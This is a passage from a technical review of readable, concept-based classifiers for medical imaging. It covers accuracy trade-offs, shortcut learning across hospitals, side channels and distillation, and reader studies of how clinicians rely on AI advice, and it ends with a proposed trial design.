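The audit requires no access to named concepts, so it suits the opaque networks that most hospitals would buy. For chest X-rays, radiologists could name features such as a wider heart, a blunted costophrenic angle or raised shoulders. A developer could then test whether the network relies on each one by changing that feature alone in real films. The audit can't find features that physicians can't see, such as whatever allows the networks in Gichoya and colleagues' study to predict a patient's race.

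## Measuring what readability costs in accuracy

Before choosing a readable classifier over an opaque one, a hospital needs to know how many more patients the readable one would misclassify. Theory gives an exact limit on this number, but only when both classifiers are applied to the same patients.

### The trade-off in numbers

Let $x$ be the image, $y$ the diagnosis and $c=g(x)$ the concepts that a model computes from the image. Any rule that predicts the disease from $c$ is also a rule for predicting it from $x$, because it only adds the step of computing the concepts. So on any one population, the best rule based on concepts can't beat the best rule based on the whole image. The concepts lose

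$$I(x;y) - I(c;y) = I(x;y\mid c)$$

which is the information about the diagnosis that the image still offers to someone who already knows the concepts. If this is zero, the concepts cost nothing. If it is positive, accuracy may still not suffer, because extra information improves accuracy only when it changes a yes to a no or the reverse.

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, and 500 of them have an enlarged heart. Of those 500, 400 are sick, as are 100 of the other 500. A readable model that labels every patient with an enlarged heart sick and everyone else healthy correctly classifies 400 + 400 = 800 patients, or 80%.

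The films also contain a faint cue that nobody has named. It appears on 350 of the films with an enlarged heart, and 340 of those 350 come from sick patients. At hospital B the cue is equally common but unrelated to the disease.

| Group | Patients | Sick at hospital A | Sick at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, cue | 350 | 340 | 280 |
| Enlarged heart, no cue | 150 | 60 | 120 |
| Normal heart | 500 | 100 | 100 |

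An opaque model trained at hospital A labels patients sick only if they have both an enlarged heart and the cue. It classifies 340 + 90 + 400 = 830 patients there correctly, or 83%. The readable model uses heart size alone, which provides 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, while heart size and the cue together provide 0.43. The readable model therefore has 0.15 bits less information and is three percentage points less accurate.

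At hospital B, the same opaque model classifies only 280 + 30 + 400 = 710 patients correctly, or 71%, while the readable model stays at 80%. The best rule for hospital B would ignore the cue and also score 80%, so this result is consistent with the theory. If more than a quarter of all patients come from hospitals like B, the readable model classifies more patients correctly overall.

If the cue were a real sign of disease, it would work at hospital B too, and the readable model would misclassify 30 more patients per thousand at both hospitals. We can't tell these two cases apart using data from hospital A alone.

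Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the models make. At hospital A, the opaque model misses 160 sick patients and the readable one misses 100. The opaque model scores higher because it raises 10 false alarms, compared with 100 for the readable model. A hospital that worried more about missed disease could lower the opaque model's threshold, but the model would then make exactly the same decisions as the readable one.

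### Why a concept model can win an experiment

The theory applies to the best possible rules, but researchers compare trained networks, which learn from limited data and can be much less accurate than the best rule. A concept model can therefore be the more accurate of two trained networks even though it uses less of the image.

In Koh and colleagues' study of knee X-rays, the concept models had a typical error of 0.418 of an arthritis grade, whether the researchers trained the two stages jointly or one after the other. An ordinary network trained only on the grades had an error of 0.441. But a network that learned the concepts as a side task, while still predicting the grade from the whole image, had an error of 0.425. Most of the concept models' advantage therefore seems to come from the extra labels, and the remaining difference is within the variation between training runs.

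The task also suited concepts unusually well, because radiologists base the grade on the same findings.

The concept models were less accurate than the ordinary network when Koh and colleagues applied them to photographs of 200 bird species. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, and the network that learned concepts as a side task misidentified 16.2%. The concept model with separately trained stages misidentified 24.3%. It got only 3.4% of the attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes that is about four mistakes per bird. Training the stages jointly reduced the error to 19.9%, probably in part because it lets the network adjust the concept scores to suit the species labels, which can cause leakage.

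Koh and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case to explain when concepts help. They assumed that every relationship is linear, and that the diagnosis depends on the image only through the concepts. Suppose there are $k$ concepts and $d$ input numbers, and let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the diagnosis. For large training sets, they found that

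$$\frac{E_{\text{concept}}}{E_{\text{ordinary}}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here $E$ is a model's excess error, its error above that of the best possible rule. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the diagnosis, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the diagnosis, the upper bound rises to about 0.5.

These assumptions fit chest X-rays poorly. Radiologists often disagree about findings such as atelectasis, so the concept labels are noisy. The list of findings is also rarely complete, and the formula leaves out the accuracy lost when findings are missing.

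### A decision tree of image patches

Chen, Alfred and colleagues (2024), in *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, measured how performance on chest X-rays changes as a model gets simpler. A neural prototype tree is an ordinary network, here a ResNet-152, with its last layer replaced by a decision tree. Each branching point, or node, holds a prototype, a small patch learned from the training films. If some part of a new film resembles the patch closely enough, the film goes right; otherwise it goes left. The final branch gives the probability of disease.

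The researchers trained trees with 1 to 31 nodes for each condition and compared their average AUROC with that of a plain ResNet-152:

| Dataset | 1 node | 3 nodes | 7 nodes | 15 nodes | 31 nodes | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| CheXpert | 0.739 | 0.757 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.833 |

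A tree with one node loses 0.07 to 0.10, and a tree with 31 nodes loses nothing. The largest tree is still fairly easy to follow for a single patient, because each film passes through only five nodes. Reviewing the whole system would take much longer, because Chen and colleagues trained separate trees for the two X-ray views, so the fourteen conditions in ChestX-ray14 require 14 × 2 × 31 = 868 patches.

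Small trees were also less fair. On ChestX-ray14, the average gap between age groups in the share of disease detected was 0.112 for trees with one node and 0.032 for trees with 31. Patients under 25 usually fared worst. The researchers suggest that a very simple tree can't capture patterns that matter only in smaller groups.

But we can learn little from these results about how much accuracy a classifier loses by using readable features, because the patches have no names and no radiologist evaluated them. A patch over the heart could stand for the heart's width, its paleness or a wire. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes between a readable calculation and readable inputs to it. The prototype tree has a readable calculation but lacks readable inputs. The table therefore shows that using a simple calculation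 loses almost no accuracy when an opaque network can choose the inputs freely.

### KnoBo and reversed shortcuts

The concept model KnoBo has named inputs, and its developers tested it on shortcuts much like the one at hospital A. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads medical articles from PubMed and proposes 150 concepts as questions, such as whether the film shows ground-glass opacity.
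2. Another language model answers each question for the reports in MIMIC-CXR, which provides the concept labels.
3. For each concept, a small classifier learns to predict the label from the internal code of a pretrained image network.
4. A weighted sum of the concept scores gives the diagnosis. A penalty discourages weights whose sign contradicts what a language model expects, such as a negative weight from consolidation to pneumonia.

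The researchers created shortcuts by taking all the positive training films from one group and all the negative ones from another, for example positives from men and negatives from women. They then tested the models on new films with the same pairing and on films with the pairing reversed. They did this with sex, age, race, the patient's position and the source of the film (NIH or Stanford). They also tested the models on five ordinary chest X-ray collections with random splits.

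The table gives average accuracy in percent. A linear probe leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a weighted sum on its code.

| Model | Same pairing | Reversed pairing | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully retrained image network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 |
| Network retrained on concept labels, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 |
| KnoBo's concepts plus an opaque part | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 |
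| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 |

On ordinary data, KnoBo was 0.7 points behind the linear probe. It was 5.5 points behind when the shortcut held and 28 points ahead when the shortcut reversed. The two-hospital example showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

An average accuracy of 58.8% is still poor, since guessing would give 50% on these tests. KnoBo scored 79.0% with race reversed and 78.6% with sex reversed, but only 52.3% with source, 45.3% with position and 38.8% with age. The scores below 50%, for position and age, show that it still relied on the shortcut. This makes sense, because a portable film magnifies the heart and many real findings become more common with age. Named concepts can carry a shortcut if the findings themselves differ between the groups.

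The bottleneck may not be the main reason for KnoBo's robustness. The network retrained on the same concept labels without a bottleneck scored 55.1% on the reversed films. But it did much worse than KnoBo on ordinary data, so the bottleneck may have preserved accuracy more than it added robustness.

The loss of accuracy was clearer on skin images. KnoBo scored 78.1% on ordinary data, against 82.8% for the linear probe, although it was again far ahead when the shortcuts reversed (70.5% against 52.1%). Yang and colleagues attribute the lower score on ordinary data to the lack of a large collection of skin images with written descriptions from which to learn the concepts.

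The early COVID-19 collections show that the training condition is realistic, but real differences between hospitals are usually milder than a complete reversal of the pairing. So although the results show which model relies more on a shortcut, they can't be used to predict how much accuracy either would lose at a particular new hospital.

### Adding more concepts

The most obvious way to close the accuracy gap is to name more of what the image contains. A longer list can only add information for the prediction, and a very short one can reduce accuracy substantially. Wesp and colleagues extracted ten sparse features from a scan model, and predictions from those features lost about a quarter of the model's performance above guessing.

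More concepts take longer to check. A radiologist who spent five seconds on each of KnoBo's 150 concepts would need more than twelve minutes per X-ray. Some concepts may also be impossible to check. Two medical students rated a sample of the chest X-ray concepts at 3.70 out of 4 for relevance to the diagnosis, but only 2.77 for how easily someone could verify them on the image.

An added concept can also be a shortcut. If someone at hospital A named the faint cue and put it on the list, the readable model would reach 83% there and fall to 71% at hospital B, just like the opaque one. With the readable model, though, a clinician could see the cue on the list, ask what it has to do with the disease and remove it.

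### Adding an unreadable side channel

A developer can also add a side channel, which lets some of the missing information bypass the concepts as unnamed numbers. This can raise the model's accuracy to that of an opaque network, whichever concepts the model uses, but the concepts then no longer explain the whole prediction.

The fourth model in the KnoBo table combines KnoBo's list of concepts with the output of an opaque predictor. It had the best accuracy on ordinary data, 1.6 points above KnoBo, but scored 28 points lower on the reversed films, almost the same as the linear probe. It also computed its concept scores by a different method, which may explain part of the difference, but the match with the linear probe suggests that the opaque predictor largely determined its output.

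Debot and Marra propose measuring this dependence by switching the side channel off. They replace its values with ones that don't depend on the image and count how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = P(\text{prediction with side channel} = \text{prediction without it})$$

In the two-hospital example, suppose the cue reaches the prediction through a side channel. Without that channel, the model labels every patient with an enlarged heart as sick, which changes its answer for the 150 patients with an enlarged heart and no cue. The score is therefore 0.85. A score this high can mislead, because those 150 patients account for the entire difference between 80% and 71% at hospital B.

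The score is also less precise than Debot and Marra state. They report a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 images, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

In experiments on face photographs and handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel. One task was to add two digits. The models used the side channel even though the concepts were the digits themselves and so contained everything needed for the task.

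Penalizing a model for relying on the side channel made it rely more on its concepts, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. In a model that judged whether a face looked young, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as gray hair. The loss was much larger when the second stage was too simple for the task. On the digits, a model whose second stage was a weighted sum could not both rely on its concepts and reach high accuracy.

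A side channel also makes corrections less reliable. Koh and colleagues point out that its unnamed numbers may carry information about a concept that the user has just changed. A radiologist could mark an opacity as absent while the side channel still encoded it as present.

### Learning from an opaque teacher

In distillation, a smaller or simpler model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. A label only marks a film as pneumonia, while a teacher's output of 0.6 also indicates that the case is doubtful. The finished model can still predict from concepts alone.

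Tapli and colleagues trained a concept model to imitate a linear probe when classifying everyday photographs. On 100 types of object, this distillation raised the concept model's accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, closing about a third of the gap to the probe's 91.30%. On photographs of 365 kinds of places, it raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the probe's 47.33%.

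The choice of image-text model used to supply the concept scores for training made more difference. With the same image network, accuracy on the objects was about 85.6% with one image-text model and 90.1% with another. This suggests that much of the gap came from poor concept scores, which the teacher couldn't correct. The researchers also warn that distilled models still need testing for leakage, since the teacher may lead them to use information in the scores that the concept names don't describe.

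*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher to choose the concepts. It starts with thousands of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder and builds a short list in rounds. In each round, it finds the images on which the concept model differs most from the teacher, looks for image regions that only the teacher uses, and adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference. An automated system names the features after selection.

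Across six image collections, the method came within 0.4 points of the teacher on average, with about 145 features. Choosing features at random required 231 features and left a gap of 2.1 points. On skin lesions, the only medical images in the study, the method came within two points of the teacher but needed many more features than on most of the other collections.

This is the smallest average gap of the methods described here, but Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that a concept model trained to imitate a teacher will reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on. A distilled version of the opaque model from hospital A would learn to use the cue and fail at hospital B. The researchers argue that a shortcut is easier to spot among a few dozen named features, which is plausible if the names are right, but they haven't yet verified the automatic names.

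### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, because many models perform about equally well and at least one of them is probably readable. Debot and Marra, by contrast, consider a performance gap inevitable in practice because developers can rarely list all the concepts that a task requires.

Two studies of knee X-rays show why each view fits some tasks. When Koh and colleagues predicted the arthritis grade from concepts, they lost no accuracy, because the concepts were the findings doctors use to define the grade. But when Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict pain, it used information in the X-rays that the standard grade leaves out.

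In the race study by Gichoya and colleagues, networks also detected something that radiologists can't name. The study is weaker evidence that limiting a classifier to readable features makes it less accurate at medical tasks, because race isn't a diagnosis and a classifier that uses it may be relying on a shortcut. The knee pain result is more relevant because doctors want to explain and treat pain.

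Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when the label summarizes findings visible on the film, as with cardiomegaly. It is weaker when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or the patient's later health. A readable model may still exist in those cases, but someone would first have to discover and name its features.

Nearly all the labels in the chest X-ray tests come from radiologists' reports. If a network detects a sign that radiologists overlook, it won't be in the report, and the network's answer may even count as wrong. Such tests favor models that use the findings radiologists already describe. KnoBo's small loss of accuracy on ordinary data may therefore understate how much its concepts leave out.

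### What a fair comparison requires

Both models should start from the same pretrained network, or backbone. In the experiments of Tapli and colleagues, the best concept model on the strongest backbone reached 96.14% on the object photographs, and a linear probe on the same backbone reached 96.56%, so using concepts lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Comparing that concept model with a linear probe on an older ResNet, which reached 91.30%, would wrongly suggest that concepts add almost five points.

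The opaque model used for comparison also has to be strong. KnoBo appears to gain 2.9 points on ordinary data when compared with the fully retrained network, but it loses 0.7 when compared with the linear probe. XpertCausal's lead over a plain network (0.797 against 0.683) is doubtful because that network may also be a weak baseline, and it was trained without the concept labels.

The concept model needs a check for leakage as well, because hidden information in its scores would make the measured gap too small.

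Both models then need testing at hospitals that contributed no training data, with their thresholds unchanged. Constructed shortcuts like those in the KnoBo study can reveal weaknesses, but learning how often those weaknesses matter requires natural data from several hospitals. The reference labels should come from radiologists who read the films for the study or, where possible, from a source such as CT. Otherwise the test can't count a model as correct when it detects a finding that the original report doesn't mention.

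Finally, researchers should report an AUROC for each disease, with a margin of error. An average can hide a large loss on one disease behind small gains on others, and overall accuracy can be nearly meaningless when diseases are rare, as with CLAP's score of 0.903. Detecting small differences also requires many films. With 1,000 films, the margin of error for an accuracy of 73% is nearly three points either way, four times the gap between KnoBo and the linear probe.

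But AUROC isn't sufficient by itself. In the two-hospital example, the opaque model's AUROC is 0.86 at hospital A and 0.80 at hospital B, while the readable model's is 0.80 at both. At hospital B, the opaque model gets 90 more patients wrong than the readable one despite having the same AUROC. It ranks patients there no worse than the readable model does, but the threshold from hospital A is wrong for hospital B. A comparison should therefore also give the number of missed cases and false alarms at the threshold doctors would use.

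## Testing whether readable features help the clinician

Accurate, readable features might not improve diagnosis, because doctors could ignore them or agree with them without looking at the X-ray. Researchers test for this with a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose cases whose answers the researchers already know. The full design has three conditions: the image alone, the image with the AI's prediction, and the image with the prediction and an explanation. Comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds.

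A test of whether readable features help doctors has to include some cases where the AI's prediction is wrong. If the AI is always right, a doctor can't do better than agree with it every time, so an explanation that only made doctors more likely to agree would look like a success.

### Scoring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, each can be scored as a share of cases. Suppose a doctor reads 100 films and the AI is right on 80 of them:

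| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rejects right advice (80 films) | 8 | 4 |
| Doctor follows wrong advice (20 films) | 12 | 14 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 70% |
| Films diagnosed correctly | 80 | 82 |

The explanation raises accuracy by two points even though it makes the doctor more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. If the AI were right on only half the films and the doctor's habits stayed the same, the explanation would lower accuracy from 65% to 62.5%. It raises accuracy only when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The overall result of a reader study therefore depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers include.

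These shares also include some mistakes that the AI didn't cause. A doctor who would have missed a faint pneumothorax anyway isn't over-relying on the AI when it also misses the pneumothorax. To exclude such cases, researchers can record the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's advice and count only the diagnoses that change afterward.

When the answer is a number, they can measure how far the advice moved it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did this for estimates of a fetus's age from ultrasound. With $\hat y_1$ as the clinician's first estimate, $\hat y_m$ as the model's and $\hat y_2$ as the clinician's final one, the weight of advice is

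$$\mathrm{WoA} = \frac{\hat y_1-\hat y_2}{\hat y_1-\hat y_m}$$

A clinician who starts at 30 weeks, sees a model estimate of 34 and settles on 33 has a weight of 3/4. Nicolson and colleagues count any move toward the model as reliance, and as over-reliance if the model was further from the truth than the clinician's first estimate. This definition can penalize good judgment. Suppose the true age is 31 weeks, the clinician first estimates 30 and the model estimates 33. A clinician who then moves to 31 is exactly right but counts as over-relying.

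Ten clinicians estimated ages from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with similar training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days alone to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation, but the last drop was not statistically significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it. The explanations seemed to help six clinicians, whose error fell by up to 7.1 days, and hinder the other four, whose error rose by up to 4.6. Practice may account for part of the improvement, because the explanations always came last.

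### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Heat maps could in principle warn doctors that a model is biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using cases of acute respiratory failure. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. HealthDay (2023) reported that each clinician saw nine cases, including two without AI as a baseline.

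With a normal model and its explanations, clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline, a figure that combines the effects of the prediction and the heat map. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the drop, according to the summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023). Many people want heat maps to prevent such errors.

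Another randomized experiment compared two kinds of explanation. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice, supposedly from an AI, that was right on six and wrong on two. In half of the conditions, the explanation was boxes drawn around the relevant part of the film, and in the other half it was a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

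When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they did so only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, and the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. One film showed a collapsed right lung. With a box and correct advice, 67 of 69 physicians diagnosed it correctly. When the advice was pneumonia instead, only 7 of 26 did.

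The physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. With boxes, they spent about 19 seconds on right advice and 20 on wrong advice, so they don't seem to have checked the wrong advice much more carefully. But every condition in the experiment included AI advice with an explanation. The results therefore show that boxes worked better than examples when the advice was right, but not whether either worked better than a prediction alone.

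Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without an explanation. They gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a written diagnosis and sometimes with arrows pointing to the abnormality, and analyzed six of the cases. The arrows raised accuracy by about 5.7 points among internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already right most of the time.

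All the advice in this study was correct, so the arrows may have improved the physicians' judgment or just made them more willing to agree with it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, using the same cases, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice. The study also fell short of its planned 128 participants in each group.

Neither experiment used a working classifier. Radiologists prepared the advice, boxes, examples and arrows by hand. This gives researchers good control over what readers see, but the explanations can't be faithful or unfaithful, because no model made the predictions. Real heat maps are often much less precise than a radiologist's arrow.

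### Annotated brain scans

The largest recent test of annotations concerns bleeding in the brain. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees read 50 head CT scans three times, in random order: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and an annotated scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. The study later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives some of the published figures.

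Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice did. Annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading without advice. At that rate, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. This estimate excludes scans on which the AI was wrong, and it combines the benefit of the annotations with that of the prediction itself.

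The finding about under-reliance probably depends in part on the mix of cases, because each reader had 40 chances per session to reject correct advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice. If the AI were wrong more often, for example at a new hospital, readers could follow wrong advice more often than they rejected correct advice.

An annotation is also especially useful for this task because a bleed is usually visible once someone points to it, so the reader can check the finding directly. Pointing to the heart on a chest X-ray doesn't help in the same way, because the reader already knows where it is and needs to know how wide it is.

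### Explanations in words

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared showing a prediction alone with explaining it through similar images, heat maps, or text from a language model. In the study, 623 lay participants judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) says the results were published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Every kind of explanation improved the lay participants' accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI. Text from the language model raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with no explanation.

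Text explanations helped radiologists in one study. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) collected 2,020 diagnoses from 101 radiologists who had advice from GPT-4, now an old language model. The advice was a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step reasoning, while the ranked list made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

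This kind of reasoning can mention findings that a radiologist can look for on the image, which might explain the difference. But a language model's written reasons may not be the ones behind its diagnosis, so this still does not test the features the prediction depends on.

### The few tests of named features

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found 51, of which only six tested concept-based explanations. They excluded 90 other papers at the final stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

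The closest test of readable features comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. They then saw the same images with the features that dermatologists use to recognize melanoma, described in words and marked on the images.

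Average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of roughly half an image per dermatologist. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. The dermatologists always saw the named features second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images again. The researchers had also added a separate output for the diagnosis to improve its accuracy, which suggests that the diagnosis did not rest entirely on the features shown.

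*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a true concept bottleneck model that clinicians could correct. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed 10 skin images with the model, which showed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". They could change each concept with a slider and watch the diagnosis update.

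Seven of the doctors made 93 changes with the sliders, and only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. The corrections often made the concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the diagnoses. Predictions did improve in the knee experiment by Koh and colleagues, where a computer replaced concepts with their recorded values. Doctors correct only a few concepts, and not necessarily the ones that most influence the model.

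When doctors didn't use the sliders on an image, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images overall. When they did use the sliders, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. But doctors may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model. The study was also too small to measure accuracy well, and every doctor saw the concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

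A parallel experiment with 104 participants did include a group without concepts, but the task was blackjack. With a good model, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time without concepts and 91.0% with them. With a worse model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The combined effect was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). An ordinary two-sided test would give p of about 0.08.

The direct evidence from these experiments that readable features help is limited to a small gain for melanoma and a suggestive result from a card game. None of these studies gave doctors a measured heart width or lung size. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that their explanations confused some clinicians because sonographers normally reason from measurements and landmarks. This is a good reason to test measurements, but it doesn't show that they help clinicians.

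### Why trust can rise without accuracy

An explanation can make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". For example, a box drawn around the lower lung may lead a doctor to agree that the patient has pneumonia, even though the box adds no evidence.

Doctors may also trust an explanation because it repeats what they already think. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study of skin images, found that clinicians' trust was slightly higher when the AI named the same features they did. The correlation was only 0.087. The analysis covered only images on which the clinician and the AI agreed about the diagnosis, so familiar reasons can raise trust without changing the diagnosis.

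Clinicians' trust can also fall even when a tool is useful. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust when the program showed how much each feature contributed (4.62) than when they saw the Centor score, a simple checklist (4.95). A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace a count of right and wrong diagnoses.

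Measured features could work better because a doctor can refute them more easily, but only by repeating the measurement. The physicians who spent about 20 seconds on wrong advice might well have accepted a wrong measurement line as readily as a wrong box.

Some mistakes also don't show up in a list of correct features. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, marking the lesions on cancer scans helped radiologists find errors about individual lesions but didn't let them check how the program combined the lesions into a stage.

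### What a decisive trial would look like

A decisive trial would use one concept model throughout, with features that had already passed tests against ground truth and tests for leakage. Only the display would differ, so a better result couldn't come from a better model. Four arms would be enough for the main question:

1. The X-ray alone.
2. The X-ray and the predicted probability.
3. The same, with a box around the relevant region.
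4. The same as the second arm, with a few readable features, such as the heart width drawn on the film, each feature's effect on the probability, and a way to correct it.

Comparing the fourth arm with the second would show whether readable features help, and comparing it with the third would show whether they help more than pointing. A smaller fifth arm could show doctors plausible features unrelated to the prediction. If these helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from persuasion or from reminding doctors what to check. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar control, in which the researchers shuffled the explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians.

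**Planted errors.** About one prediction in five should be wrong, preferably with mistakes the model really makes. The errors should include:

- a wrong measurement that the film exposes, such as a line that runs past the edge of the heart
- a correct measurement that leads to a wrong conclusion, such as a ratio of 0.54 after a shallow breath
- a shortcut, such as a chest drain that makes the model report a collapsed lung

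A fourth type pairs a right diagnosis with a wrong feature. This is common. *ReCAP* (2026) reports that 27% of the correct diagnoses made by the strongest earlier method it tested rested on at least one wrongly predicted concept. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the wrong feature would be under-relying on the classifier, and readable features could make this mistake more frequent. The researchers should also check with other doctors beforehand that the errors are recognizable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that a pilot for its intensive care simulation found 93% agreement on which recommendations were safe.

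The main outcome could be the share of the AI's errors that doctors repeat, provided they don't reject more of its correct advice. Without that condition, a display that made doctors distrust all of the AI's advice would count as a success. The reference diagnosis should come from CT or later tests where possible. The trial should also report sensitivity and specificity separately. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT*, AI raised readers' sensitivity for critical abnormalities from 82.8% to 89.7% but lowered their specificity from 84.5% to 78.9%.

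Doctors should record a first impression before the advice appears. Doing so might reduce over-reliance, since Xu and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. Some doctors should therefore see everything at once, as they might in a hospital.

**Sample size.** Suppose doctors follow 60% of wrong predictions without readable features, and the trial should detect a drop to 50%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each arm needs

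$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

readings with wrong advice. Readings by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so the real number is higher. If each doctor reads ten films with wrong advice and the correlation between those readings is 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 730. That means 73 doctors per arm, or about 290 for the four main arms, with 50 films each. Separate answers for radiologists and emergency physicians would take about twice as many. The films should come from a much larger pool, because a result based on the same ten errors might not apply to others.

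By comparison, the 220 physicians in the experiment with boxes and examples produced only 191 and 238 readings with wrong advice. Even ignoring the resemblance between readings, that was enough to reliably detect a difference of about 12 points. The brain-scan trial had about 1,250 such readings in each condition, because all 125 participants read every scan in every condition. A chest X-ray trial could do the same if it left enough time between sessions, so recruiting enough doctors is not the main obstacle.
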